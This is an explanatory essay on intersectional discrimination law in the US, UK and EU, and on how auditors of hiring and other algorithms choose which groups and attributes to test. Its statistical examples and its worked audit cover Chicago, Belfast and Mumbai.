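Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term "intersectionality" in this article, argued that the court tested sex discrimination claims against white women's experience and race discrimination claims against Black men's, so Black women could win only if their experience matched one or the other. She compared them to someone injured at an intersection by cars that may have come from one road, the other or both, where the skid marks don't always show which.

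Other courts made the opposite mistake. Moore, a Black woman at Hughes Helicopters, had figures showing a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs. The court wouldn't let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination "only as a Black female", so she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. There were so few Black women that two more promotions would have produced the expected number. In a third case, two Black women proved extensive race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court gave back pay only to Black women because it had not let the two represent Black men.

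Crenshaw admits that her complaints look inconsistent, since she objects both when courts treat Black women like everyone else and when they treat them as different. She answers that discrimination against Black women can take either form. A court therefore has to look at what an employer did before deciding whom the plaintiffs resemble.

### Combined claims today

American courts now mostly accept claims that combine characteristics such as race and sex. An appeals court ruled in 1980 that treating Black men and white women well does not rule out discrimination against Black women. Another extended this reasoning to older women after the new owner of a Colorado casino laid off many of its staff. Title VII doesn't cover age, but Lucero (2020), in *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC*, held that a woman over 40 can still sue under it if the employer would have kept a man of her age.

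The judge cited a study of 40,000 job applications that found much stronger evidence of age discrimination against older women than against older men. He also relied on *Bostock*, the 2020 ruling on gay and transgender workers, to drop a requirement that the plaintiff show discrimination against older women in general. She only has to show that her own sex made the difference.

Such cases can be hard to win. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015) cites a study by Minna Kotkin, who found that employers won 96 per cent of a sample of summary judgment rulings (decisions without a trial) when workers alleged several kinds of discrimination, compared with 73 per cent for discrimination claims in general. Workers with weak evidence may be more likely to list every ground they can, so the gap doesn't prove that judges dislike combined claims.

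British law is further behind. In 2004 the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal should have considered race and sex separately in the claim that Kamlesh Bahl, an Asian woman, brought against the Law Society. Section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010* would allow a claim based on a combination of two characteristics, but ministers have not brought it into force. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to strengthen this protection. In March 2026 the government published sample clauses on pay-gap reporting instead of a full draft bill, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). By May it still had not introduced the bill, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026).

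In 2016, the EU's highest court rejected a discrimination claim that combined age and sexual orientation. David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a pension if he died first. The scheme paid survivors only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was over 60. Straight colleagues of his age and younger gay colleagues could have met the condition. The court found no unlawful discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that combining them created "no new category of discrimination", according to Thompsons' *Survivor pension*.

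Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, sees signs of change because the EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency mentions intersectional discrimination by name. Courts may now consider such discrimination in cases about sex and pay, and member states had until June 2026 to adopt the rules, according to the European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work*. The directive would not have helped Parris, because his complaint was about age and sexual orientation.

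### Every rate is 50 per cent

An auditor can repeat the Missouri court's mistake with a spreadsheet. Suppose a system selects only men from group A and only women from group B, and 100 people of each kind apply:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both sex and group, yet the system rejected every woman in A and every man in B.

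Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. A developer can cause it accidentally by correcting a model for one characteristic at a time.

New York's hiring audits cross sex with race, so they would expose this system if A and B were races. But an audit that crosses only two characteristics can miss a harm that depends on three. A system could code sex, race and age group as 0 or 1 each, and select only people whose three numbers add up to 0 or 2. Every table that crosses two of the characteristics would then show a selection rate of 50 per cent in each cell, even though people in four of the eight full combinations are never selected. Real systems are rarely this neat, but an auditor can't assume that checking pairs is enough.

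Kearns and colleagues therefore proposed checking every subgroup in a large collection, such as all the combinations of the recorded characteristics. They score each one like this:

Score = subgroup's share of all applicants × gap between its selection rate and the overall rate

The women in A are a quarter of the applicants, and their rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. A system passes if no subgroup's score exceeds a limit the auditor set in advance.

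### Five hundred and twelve subgroups

The number of subgroups soon becomes a problem. Nine characteristics with two values each make 2⁹ = 512 full combinations. If 10,000 applicants are spread evenly among them, each has about 20 people. When half of them get through, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) = 0.22

A measured rate of 50 per cent could therefore easily reflect a true rate of 30 or 70 per cent. Real applicants are spread unevenly, so some combinations would have hundreds of people and many would have none. An auditor may also care about broader groups, such as disabled women of any race or age. Each characteristic then has three settings (one value, the other, or either), which makes 19,682 groups.

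Testing so many groups produces false alarms. If a system gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of being selected, about 4 per cent of subgroups of 20 will still have five or fewer people selected, or 15 or more. An auditor who investigates every such result among the 512 subgroups will investigate about 21 false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 512 tests, the threshold is about 0.0001, and a subgroup of 20 is flagged only if at most one person is selected, or at least 19 are. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses real harm. If the system selects one subgroup at 25 per cent, half the normal rate, the correction cuts the chance of detecting this from 62 per cent to 2 per cent.

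A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an auditor flags. With this method, the auditor can flag a subgroup in which two of 20 people were selected, provided that at least five subgroups have results that extreme. This suits an audit better, because a flag only starts an investigation and a few false alarms are acceptable.

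The score that Kearns and colleagues use gives small subgroups less weight. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, explain that many subgroups have too few people for anyone to estimate their rates reliably. The weighting is statistically sensible, but it can give severe harm to a small subgroup a very low score. If a system with an overall rejection rate of 50 per cent in a population of 10,000 rejects all 20 members of a subgroup, the score is 0.002 × 0.50 = 0.001. A gap of half a percentage point for a group of 2,000 gets the same score.

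Statisticians can also get a steadier estimate of the rate for a small subgroup, such as disabled women, by drawing partly on larger groups that overlap with it, such as all women and all disabled people. But unless the data strongly suggest otherwise, the estimated disadvantage for disabled women will typically be roughly the sum of the disadvantages associated with being a woman and being disabled. Crenshaw argued that the combined disadvantage can differ from that sum.

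### Searching for the worst-treated group

Instead of testing 19,682 groups one at a time, an auditor can train a second model to predict, from the recorded characteristics, whom the audited model rejects. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is very hard for a computer in the worst case, but they got useful results by using standard learning methods as a shortcut.

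Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019) built a search of this kind in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*. They first reweight the data so that people of different races are alike in other recorded respects, such as criminal history. They then train a model to find the part of the data where race and the system's decision are most closely associated. That part may still include many people the system treats fairly, so they repeatedly give more weight to cases that break the pattern. This narrows the group towards the people treated most unfairly, and the search stops when the group reaches a minimum size.

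Researchers looked for harmed groups among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants with little criminal history were three times as likely as similar defendants of other races to get a high-risk rating for violent reoffending. On three other datasets, the researchers found that models still discriminated against small groups after being corrected for discrimination against large ones.

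The sample needed for such a search grows slowly with the number of possible groups but quickly with the precision an auditor wants. Halving the error takes about four times as many people. A search can also find patterns that arose by chance. Auditors usually guard against this by searching half the records and testing the result on the other half, which leaves even fewer people in each subgroup.

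More computing power won't help if the data have no column for disability, or if only three disabled women over 50 applied. Combining several years of applications might help with the small numbers, provided the system stayed the same. A confirmed gap does not prove discrimination, but Grazioso and colleagues note that under EU law it may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

### The driver at number 4A

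A subgroup search combines characteristics that someone has already recorded because they seemed to matter. Companies also sort people by facts that few people would consider characteristics. For example, some Dutch drivers were charged higher insurance premiums because of the letter in their flat number.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that studies its unpaid bills. It finds that among people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987, 5 per cent disappear owing an average of €1,000. The company asks everyone in this group for a €1,000 deposit and other customers for €100. They assume that the group has the same mix of sexes, ages and ethnicities as the country, which is far-fetched but rules out indirect discrimination.

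Customers in this group could still have complaints. If most of them are poor, the deposit makes inequality worse. They may not see what their car has to do with their electricity bill. 95 per cent of them will never miss a payment. The company's average loss is only €50 per customer in the group, so a court could reasonably ask why it needs a €1,000 deposit from each of them.

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that groups like this deserve protection even though they are unlike the groups discrimination law was written for. Judges have often protected traits that people can't change. Wachter thinks traits an algorithm picks out can be unchangeable in practice, for five reasons. People may not know which trait counted against them (opacity), or may know it only roughly (vagueness). The trait that matters may be different next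 month (instability). It may be something people can't control or even perceive, such as a signal from their phone (involuntariness and invisibility). And there may be no ordinary word or idea for the group (lack of a social concept), so its members can't recognise one another or organise.

A driver at number 4A could move to number 6, but she would have to know that the letter in her address was raising her premium. Wachter's theory explains well why she is stuck, but less well what is wrong if the insurer publishes the surcharge on its website. The driver then knows the trait, and it is clear, but she would probably still find it unfair to pay more for a letter. Secrecy seems to be a separate wrong, which EU data protection law already addresses. In a 2025 case about a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian customer a contract, the EU's highest court held that people are entitled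 to an explanation of such automated decisions that is clear and detailed enough to let them contest the result.

### A list with room for additions

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius propose changing the legal list instead of the theory behind it. They want countries to adopt a general ban on discrimination with a semi-closed list of grounds, to which judges can add. People could use the ban against companies as well as the state, and it would apply more widely than the bans with semi-closed lists in the European Convention and the EU Charter.

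Under a closed list, the driver would need data linking flat numbers to a listed ground. A provision with no list would let her sue directly, but companies would have little idea which distinctions were risky. A semi-closed list gives judges listed grounds to compare a new ground with. The more a distinction resembles those based on prejudice or stereotypes, the stronger the company's reasons must be. Over time, judges could also recognise poverty as a ground.

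Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius would leave the list of permitted justifications open, because nobody can foresee every use of an algorithm. A company would have to show that its distinction served a legitimate aim, was necessary and did not burden people too much. The Dutch insurer might show that lettered flats are common in crowded streets where cars get scraped, but it would then have to explain why it doesn't use the street instead.

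They admit that this would make the law less predictable. Judges also might not accept such grounds. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights accepted place of residence as a status, though the British pensioners living abroad who brought the case lost, so a flat number might also be accepted. A web browser would be harder to defend as a personal characteristic.

### Unfair or discriminatory?

Some philosophers and lawyers would say that the driver has been treated unfairly but not discriminated against. People in lettered flats have no shared identity, and nobody has kept them out of schools or jobs. They are not a socially salient group, which Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination requires. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a similar distinction in law. A right to non-discrimination treats certain reasons as suspect from the start and protects people whom others have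 stigmatised. A general right to equal treatment requires a reasonable justification for any difference in treatment, including a slightly higher tax on one type of car. On this view, calling the surcharge discrimination wastes judges' time and makes the word less serious.

One reply is that salience was never a good requirement, as the example of the applicant with attached ear lobes suggests. Another is that judges who hear apparently trivial cases may discover a pattern that matters.

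The best reply comes from *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), in which Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer does not necessarily wrong anyone, but that people have a serious complaint when the same algorithm shuts them out of much of a labour market. In the earlier example of a woman applying for 20 jobs, one employer's dislike of her ear lobes barely lowered her chance of an offer. If all 20 employers use a program that rejects her for an odd reason, her chance falls to zero, whether or not there is a name for people like her.

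This reply works for a credit score that most banks use, but much less well for one insurer's surcharge, because the driver can switch to another insurer. An auditor who examines a single company may therefore be unable to tell how much harm a strange distinction does, since the harm depends on how many other companies draw the same distinction.

### Asking people who they are

An auditor who doesn't know which groups to check can ask the people the system affects. Belitz, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2022) propose this in *Constructing categories* for software that teaches mathematics. Such programs estimate what each student knows and whether she is paying attention, then choose her next exercise. A student who is still learning English may misread a question, and the program may classify her mistake as carelessness.

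The researchers ask students to answer the question "Who am I?" in up to 20 ways. They sort the answers into broad categories, such as interests, and narrower ones, such as sport or gaming, and plan to follow up with interviews. They can then compare how accurate the software is for each group. Pilot answers led them to add economic status as a category. They also suggest checking whether students see themselves as "a math person", which no discrimination statute covers but which can affect how they learn.

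The paper describes a method and some pilot answers but doesn't report whether the software served any of the new groups worse, so it can't show that surveys find harms a legal list would miss. The approach also depends on people knowing what sets them apart, and few drivers would answer "Who am I?" by mentioning that their flat number has a letter in it.

Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten, in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, object that an auditor may analyse the new categories one at a time, which would repeat the old problem. They prefer to write personas with affected people. These are descriptions of imaginary users with several identities, goals and habits. A persona could help a designer remember that a student can be a carer, a migrant and a keen programmer at once. However, an auditor cannot calculate error rates from personas because the users are imaginary, and Decker and colleagues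 have not yet tested the idea.

### Sorting the mistakes

Another approach starts from the system's mistakes and needs no categories in advance. A program splits everyone into two clusters of people with similar records. If either cluster has a higher error rate than the group before the split, the program splits again, and it stops when the clusters get too small. The auditor then looks at what the people in the cluster with the highest error rate have in common.

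Floris Holstege and colleagues (2025) used this method to audit a risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used to look for fraud between 2012 and 2023. The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. It did not use ethnicity. The researchers searched the records of more than 250,000 students for clusters with unusually high risk scores. The results pointed to a disparity between students with a non-European migration background and students of Dutch origin, which other research had already established.

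This is encouraging because the tool found a real problem without ethnicity data. But the researchers already knew what to look for. An auditor with only the clusters would have seen young vocational students living near home, and would have needed more data to learn that many came from migrant families.

Clustering also picks out a worst-off group when the differences between groups are due to chance. Suppose a system makes mistakes at random for 10 per cent of 1,000 people, and the auditor divides them into 20 clusters of 50. The worst cluster will typically have about nine mistakes, a rate of 18 per cent. Holstege and colleagues ran simulations to study such false findings. As with subgroup searches, the remedy is to form the clusters on some of the records, test them on the rest and correct for the number of clusters.

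Researchers can test a clustering method by planting errors in a system and counting how many it finds. Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022) did this with models that classify images and medical data. Their method, Domino, correctly identified 36 per cent of 1,235 groups with planted or known errors, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It could also describe a group in plain English, and its description was exactly right in 35 per cent of the settings. An auditor who finds no harmed groups with such a method should therefore not conclude that none exist.

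## Which attributes should a fairness audit examine?

An auditor has to choose which attributes to examine, because each additional one requires data about people and makes false alarms more likely. The simplest rule is to test the attributes listed in the discrimination statute. She could instead choose traits that matter socially where an employer uses the system, or traits tied to measured disadvantage. Some researchers think she should examine conditions such as poor schools as well as identity, and some critics think she shouldn't sort people by race or sex at all.

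### Law, salience and disadvantage

The main advantage of the legal list is that the company doesn't choose it, so the company can't follow it and quietly drop an attribute on which its software does badly. People can also sue over every trait on the list. But legislators wrote these lists for claimants, who usually already suspect why they lost out, not for auditors looking for gaps that nobody has noticed. A list can also be very short. India's constitution bars the state from discriminating by caste when it hires, but this rule doesn't bind private firms, so an auditor who kept to the law could leave caste out of an audit of a private employer.

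Choosing attributes by social salience would bring caste back into the audit. This approach also suits software that learns from people's decisions or writing, since it is likely to pick up the traits they act on. But it is hard to find out which traits are salient. Brazilian officials left colour out of a census while Black workers went on earning less, and a high-caste manager may sincerely believe that nobody in the office cares about caste. An audit based on salience would also miss Dutch drivers who are charged more for car insurance because their house number includes a letter, such as 4A.

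An auditor who follows Khaitan would start from disadvantage, because a new rejection adds to the ones disadvantaged people already face. This is probably the best way to decide what to test first, but it is a poor reason to leave other attributes out. Governments collect few figures about traits that aren't yet listed as protected, so the rule favours groups that already have good data. It also encourages the auditor to look only for harm to disadvantaged groups, in which case she would miss a language model that gives men lower scores.

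### Neighbourhoods and schools

An audit that groups people by both race and sex puts all Black women in one group, but their median income is $38,000 a year in the least deprived parts of California and $18,800 in the most deprived. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that auditors should also measure people's surroundings.

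They call these surroundings social determinants and define them by three conditions. A determinant belongs to a place or institution, so everyone there shares it. Social forces, such as how officials spend public money, largely explain why it varies. And if it is an average over people, nobody used those people's characteristics to decide whom to include.

School funding per pupil meets all three conditions. Race does not, because it belongs to a person. A zip code doesn't qualify either, because it is only a label for an area, and a state can improve the schools in that area but not the label. Under the condition about boundaries, the racial make-up of a zip code area counts as a determinant because postal officials ignored race when they planned their routes. The racial make-up of a "redlined" mortgage district is excluded because the mapmakers drew its boundary according to the residents'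 race.

This approach is useful because it can identify a problem that can be fixed. Tang and colleagues studied about 45,000 patients of an American hospital group that used the same breast screening guideline everywhere. White women in the poorest areas had their first screening, on average, more than three years later than white women in the richest areas. An audit by race and sex would have missed this difference. In a simulation, giving the poor areas the rich areas' screening pattern raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. The researchers don't claim to have shown what caused the delay, but a hospital could start by checking whether women in the poor areas can get to screening by bus.

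The California figures are weaker evidence. The index that ranks the areas is partly based on residents' incomes, so people in deprived areas will have low incomes almost by definition. People who start earning more also tend to move out.

An auditor can mostly treat neighbourhood like any other attribute, since comparing selection rates across levels of deprivation takes the same arithmetic as comparing them across races. The difference matters more to someone designing a remedy. Tang and colleagues argue that standard fairness methods treat differences between places as noise to remove, when they should identify the conditions that produce them.

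Tang and colleagues use a simplified model of colleges that reserve extra places for a racial minority. In this model, the quota can leave majority applicants from a poor area facing a higher admissions bar than minority applicants from a rich one. They prove that this becomes more likely as the two areas become more equal.

For example, suppose a college admits the top 15 per cent of minority applicants and the top 9 per cent of other applicants from each area. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in the rich area and from 0 to 80 in the poor one. A minority applicant from the rich area then needs 85, and a majority applicant from the poor area needs about 73. If the poor area's schools improve until its scores run up to 95, the majority applicant there needs about 86, which is more than the minority applicant from the rich area needs.

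Much depends on how the example is set up. The majority applicant's chance of a place is 9 per cent both before and after the schools improve. If the college used one cut-off for each racial group across both areas, he would face the higher one no matter how unequal the areas were. The practical warning is still sound: a quota based on race alone does nothing for him and takes places he might have won.

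The model also assumes that race does not affect how well prepared applicants from the same area are. Tang and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, to set aside racism inside schools, which they agree exists. But a discrimination audit has to look for unequal treatment of people from the same place. If an employer rejected Black applicants from every neighbourhood, an audit by neighbourhood would show only that some areas did worse than others, which would look like a problem with their schools. So an auditor should examine both identity and conditions such as neighbourhood.

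### The objection to sorting people

In 2003 Californians rejected, by nearly two to one, a proposal to stop their state from recording race for most purposes. Ward Connerly, the businessman who led the campaign for the proposal, had earlier led the successful campaign to ban racial preferences at the state's universities. He thought a government keeps racial divisions alive by continuing to ask people their race.

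An employer who sees a bad ratio in an audit may try to fix it by choosing people by race, as the Office of Legal Counsel fears. That is a fair concern about how employers use the figures, but a much weaker reason not to produce them, because an audit treats no applicant worse than another. Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the deciding vote in 2007 when the US Supreme Court stopped two school districts from assigning pupils by race, but he still listed tracking statistics by race among the things schools could do.

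Refusing to record a trait doesn't prevent a system from discriminating by it. Amsterdam's welfare model was biased against non-Dutch applicants even though it wasn't given anyone's nationality, and the city could discover this only because someone had recorded the nationalities. The objection to recording traits does support keeping those records away from the people who make the decisions.

### When groups should get different answers

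American law makes men, but not women, liable for a military draft, so a chatbot that gives both the same answer about their liability is wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, by Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025), uses this example in arguing that some tasks require treating groups differently. They wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all, and tested ten language models on them. Some methods for reducing bias made models worse at recognising differences that mattered. Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, like the draft, from questions of value, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another, because people can reasonably disagree about values.

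A hiring tool that deducts points for any career gap treats everyone alike, but it penalises people who stopped work because they were ill. An auditor might pass the tool if adding the word "disabled" to a CV doesn't change the score, even though the employer may have a legal duty to adjust for such a gap.

People also defend stereotypes by saying that groups differ, so somebody has to decide which differences justify different treatment. In hiring, the law settles most cases. It often requires different treatment for disability and rarely allows it for race. An auditor therefore can't use difference awareness to choose attributes, but it can keep her from assuming that equal scores are always the right result.

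### Standards and state laws

Official guidance mostly leaves the choice of attributes to the organisation. IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process instead of a list. Under the standard, developers should identify early on whom the system may affect, check whether the data represent those people, and keep a "bias profile", a running record of their decisions about bias. The 2023 AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its accompanying playbook similarly recommend that organisations work out which groups need separate results, preferably with the people affected. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

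Both documents are voluntary. Flexibility makes sense for guidance meant for many settings, but a company could follow either one carefully and still choose the most convenient attributes to audit.

Colorado's 2024 AI law came close to giving a list. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" by a long series of traits that included limited English proficiency and reproductive health as well as race and sex. The law never took effect, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, explains that the new version drops the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk programmes and impact assessments.

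The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps mainly duties to inform people. Employers must tell applicants when an automated tool materially influences a decision. After a rejection, they have 30 days to explain the tool's role, and they must offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The act also confirms that applicants can sue both developers and employers under existing discrimination law, and it voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Colorado employers therefore have a good reason to test their software for bias, but the act does not require a test or specify which attributes to examine.

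The law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

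California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* that this requirement doesn't apply to a tool that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception will need evidence that its tool meets these conditions, so the exception may well lead to more audits than Colorado's whole act.

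Illinois has the longest list of the three. Its ban on discriminatory AI in employment covers every characteristic in the state's human rights act. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) lists citizenship status, work authorisation, and order of protection status, which concerns court orders that protect people from abuse, among these characteristics. The state has since added family responsibilities and reproductive health decisions.

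Employers in Illinois may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. An employers' lawyer told Law360 that the ban was "somewhat revolutionary". The ban fits the argument that a zip code is only a label, although a program can often predict where someone lives from the name of a school.

Illinois published draft rules on its AI law in May 2026 and withdrew them in June, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The draft rules covered telling applicants that an employer uses AI, so they would not have helped anyone choose attributes. In July the governor signed a second law, which expressly allows indirect discrimination claims at work from January 2027, as Kilpatrick's *Illinois Enacts Civil Rights Safeguard Act* (2026) reports. An employer can defend a hiring criterion much as it can under Title VII, according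 to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Bill to Ban Disparate Impact Job Bias Goes to Pritzker* (2026). Illinois employers will therefore have to consider unequal results even if federal agencies stop doing so.

### Collecting sensitive data in Europe

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of ethnicity, religion and health data, which a European employer would need in order to check for unequal results. The EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception that let developers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The exception did not cover employers that only bought the tool.

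The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this. It replaced the old exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both developers and users of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026). An organisation that relies on it has to meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
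- it limits re-use of the data and protects people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes
- it controls and documents who has access
- no other party receives the data or gets access to it
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- it records why it needed the data

Read literally, the condition about other parties stops an employer from sending the ethnicity column to outside auditors. Lawyers will have to work out whether an auditor working under contract on the employer's own computers counts as another party.

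The deletion rule is good for privacy but makes it harder to check a correction the way Amsterdam did. A company that corrects its software and deletes the data will have to ask new people for their ethnicity before it can check the result.

Article 4a gives permission but doesn't oblige users of AI to look for bias. From December 2027, developers of high-risk hiring tools will have to examine their data for bias, but, as Grazioso and colleagues point out, the law won't specify how to measure it.

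People also have good reasons not to disclose their protected characteristics. Under German occupation, officials in the Netherlands registered the country's Jews, and the records helped the occupiers find them. About three-quarters were killed. A well-meaning purpose doesn't remove this worry. In November 2025, the EEOC went to court to make the University of Pennsylvania hand over names and contact details of Jewish employees for an investigation into antisemitism. The university and Jewish groups on campus objected. Anyone who collects such a list has to assume that someone else may later demand it.

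An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping the sensitive column in a separate file, publishing only totals, and leaving out very small groups. If a firm had two Irish Traveller applicants and reported that none advanced, it would reveal what happened to both. Tang and colleagues suggest replacing addresses with derived figures, such as an area's deprivation score, before the data reach anyone who builds or tests a model.

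### A procedure for choosing

No law or standard prescribes the steps below. They are a synthesis of the arguments and rules described so far.

1. List every characteristic over which the people affected could sue.
2. Add the traits that are salient where the organisation uses the system. Ask unions, support groups and applicants as well as managers.
3. Look for evidence of lasting disadvantage linked to each trait, and use it to decide what to test first.
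4. Work out how the trait could affect the output, whether through the inputs, the training data or the way staff use the scores.
5. Check whether the auditor can lawfully learn who belongs to each group, and whether there are enough people to detect a gap.
6. Write down a reason for each trait left out.
7. Set a date for reviewing the list.

Evidence of disadvantage affects which traits to test first and how urgent it is to fix a gap, but the auditor should still test every trait for gaps in all directions. Without written reasons, the procedure would be easy to abuse, because a company could exclude any inconvenient trait by calling it implausible. Two honest auditors could still produce different lists even if they both wrote down their reasons.

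### One CV tool in Chicago, Belfast and Mumbai

A hypothetical insurance company hires claims staff in all three cities. It scores CVs with the same program everywhere and sends the top 30 per cent to a recruiter. Each office gets 3,000 applications a year.

An auditor in Chicago starts with the federal characteristics and the longer Illinois list. Illinois prohibits age discrimination only against people who are at least 40, under the definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 3364*. Britain's Equality Act mostly doesn't apply in Belfast, where separate statutes cover religious belief, political opinion, sex, race, disability, age and sexual orientation, among others. Indian statutes that bind private employers cover sex, disability, transgender identity and HIV status.

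Asking local people would add little to the list in Chicago, where race has shaped where people live for a century. In Belfast, they would mention Catholic or Protestant background and, since the anti-immigrant riots of August 2024, ethnicity, but both are already on the legal list. This step matters most in Mumbai, where the auditor adds caste, religion and region of origin. Region matters because political parties there have campaigned against migrants from other parts of India since the 1960s.

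The evidence of disadvantage also differs between attributes. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Chicago and Boston. Résumés with white-sounding names got a call back 9.65 per cent of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.67. Addresses in richer neighbourhoods also helped. In Belfast the old employment gap between Catholics and Protestants has mostly closed, so religion there now distinguishes two groups, neither of them clearly disadvantaged, rather like those in Foran's imaginary Northern Ireland. By contrast, only about two in five disabled people of working age have a job, compared with about four in five others.

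Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell (2007) answered newspaper job adverts in India with applications from equally qualified candidates under different names. The odds of a positive reply were about a third lower for Dalit names than for high-caste Hindu names, and about two-thirds lower for Muslim names. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2009) found no such caste gap for software jobs around Delhi. Neither study covered claims handling in Mumbai, but together they give the auditor enough reason to test it for caste and religious gaps.

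The program receives only CVs, so the auditor next checks what a CV reveals. In Belfast, a school's name or a hobby such as Gaelic football often shows which community an applicant comes from. In Chicago, names and addresses can suggest race, and graduation dates reveal age. Indian CVs often include a father's name and a date of birth. She can test the effect of each detail with pairs of CVs that differ only in that detail, such as the school.

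Paired CVs can show that the program reacts to a detail, but she needs real applicants' records to find out how many people lose out. In Belfast, these are easiest to get for religion, because the company already has to monitor applicants' community background. Ethnicity is harder to audit because there are fewer minority applicants. If 7 per cent of applicants come from ethnic minorities, roughly their share of the city's population, she has 210 a year. Suppose the program selects 24 per cent of them and 30 per cent of everyone else. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance threshold, she needs about 470 minority applicants, or more than two years of records.

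An auditor in Mumbai has no ready-made data on caste. Surnames are a poor guide, since many of those ending in "-kar" come from village names and occur in several castes. So she asks applicants an optional question that uses the official categories, and she keeps the answers away from the recruiters. India's data protection law gives caste data no special protection, which makes her own safeguards more important. She also has to keep Buddhists as a separate religious group, because merging them into "other" could hide a caste gap. Buddhists are a small minority in India, but most live in Maharashtra, Mumbai's state, where many Dalits followed Ambedkar into Buddhism in 1956.

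The table lists attributes an auditor might choose. An attribute is labeled "identity" if it mainly distinguishes groups to compare, and "disadvantage" if it mainly marks people who have been held back.

| City | Attribute | Job it does | How she measures membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Race, alone and crossed with sex | Both | Applicants' answers on a voluntary form; paired CVs with different names |
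| Chicago | Sex and age | Both | Voluntary form; graduation dates |
| Chicago | Disability | Disadvantage | Voluntary form; paired CVs with and without a career gap |
| Chicago | Neighbourhood deprivation | Disadvantage | A score for each applicant's area, added after the decision |
| Belfast | Catholic or Protestant background | Mainly identity | The monitoring form that employers must use |
| Belfast | Sex and age | Both | Monitoring form; dates on the CV |
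| Belfast | Disability | Disadvantage | Voluntary form; paired CVs with and without a career gap |
| Belfast | Ethnicity | Both | Voluntary form, with several years combined; paired CVs |
| Mumbai | Caste | Both | Optional question; paired CVs with clearly different surnames |
| Mumbai | Religion | Both | Optional question, with Buddhists as a separate group |
| Mumbai | Sex and age | Both | Application form |
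| Mumbai | Region of origin | Mainly identity | Place of schooling on the CV |
| Mumbai | Language of schooling | Disadvantage | The school's teaching language, if the CV gives it |

She also records what she has left out of the comparison of real applicants:

| City | Left out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Order of protection status | A CV rarely reveals it, and collecting it could put people in danger |
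| Chicago | Religion and sexual orientation | Too few applicants answer; she uses paired CVs that mention a mosque or a gay choir |
| Chicago | Citizenship and work authorisation | Applicants may fear the question; she uses paired CVs with foreign and American degrees |
| Belfast | Political opinion | The equality-monitoring exception in British data law doesn't cover it; she uses paired CVs that mention party work |
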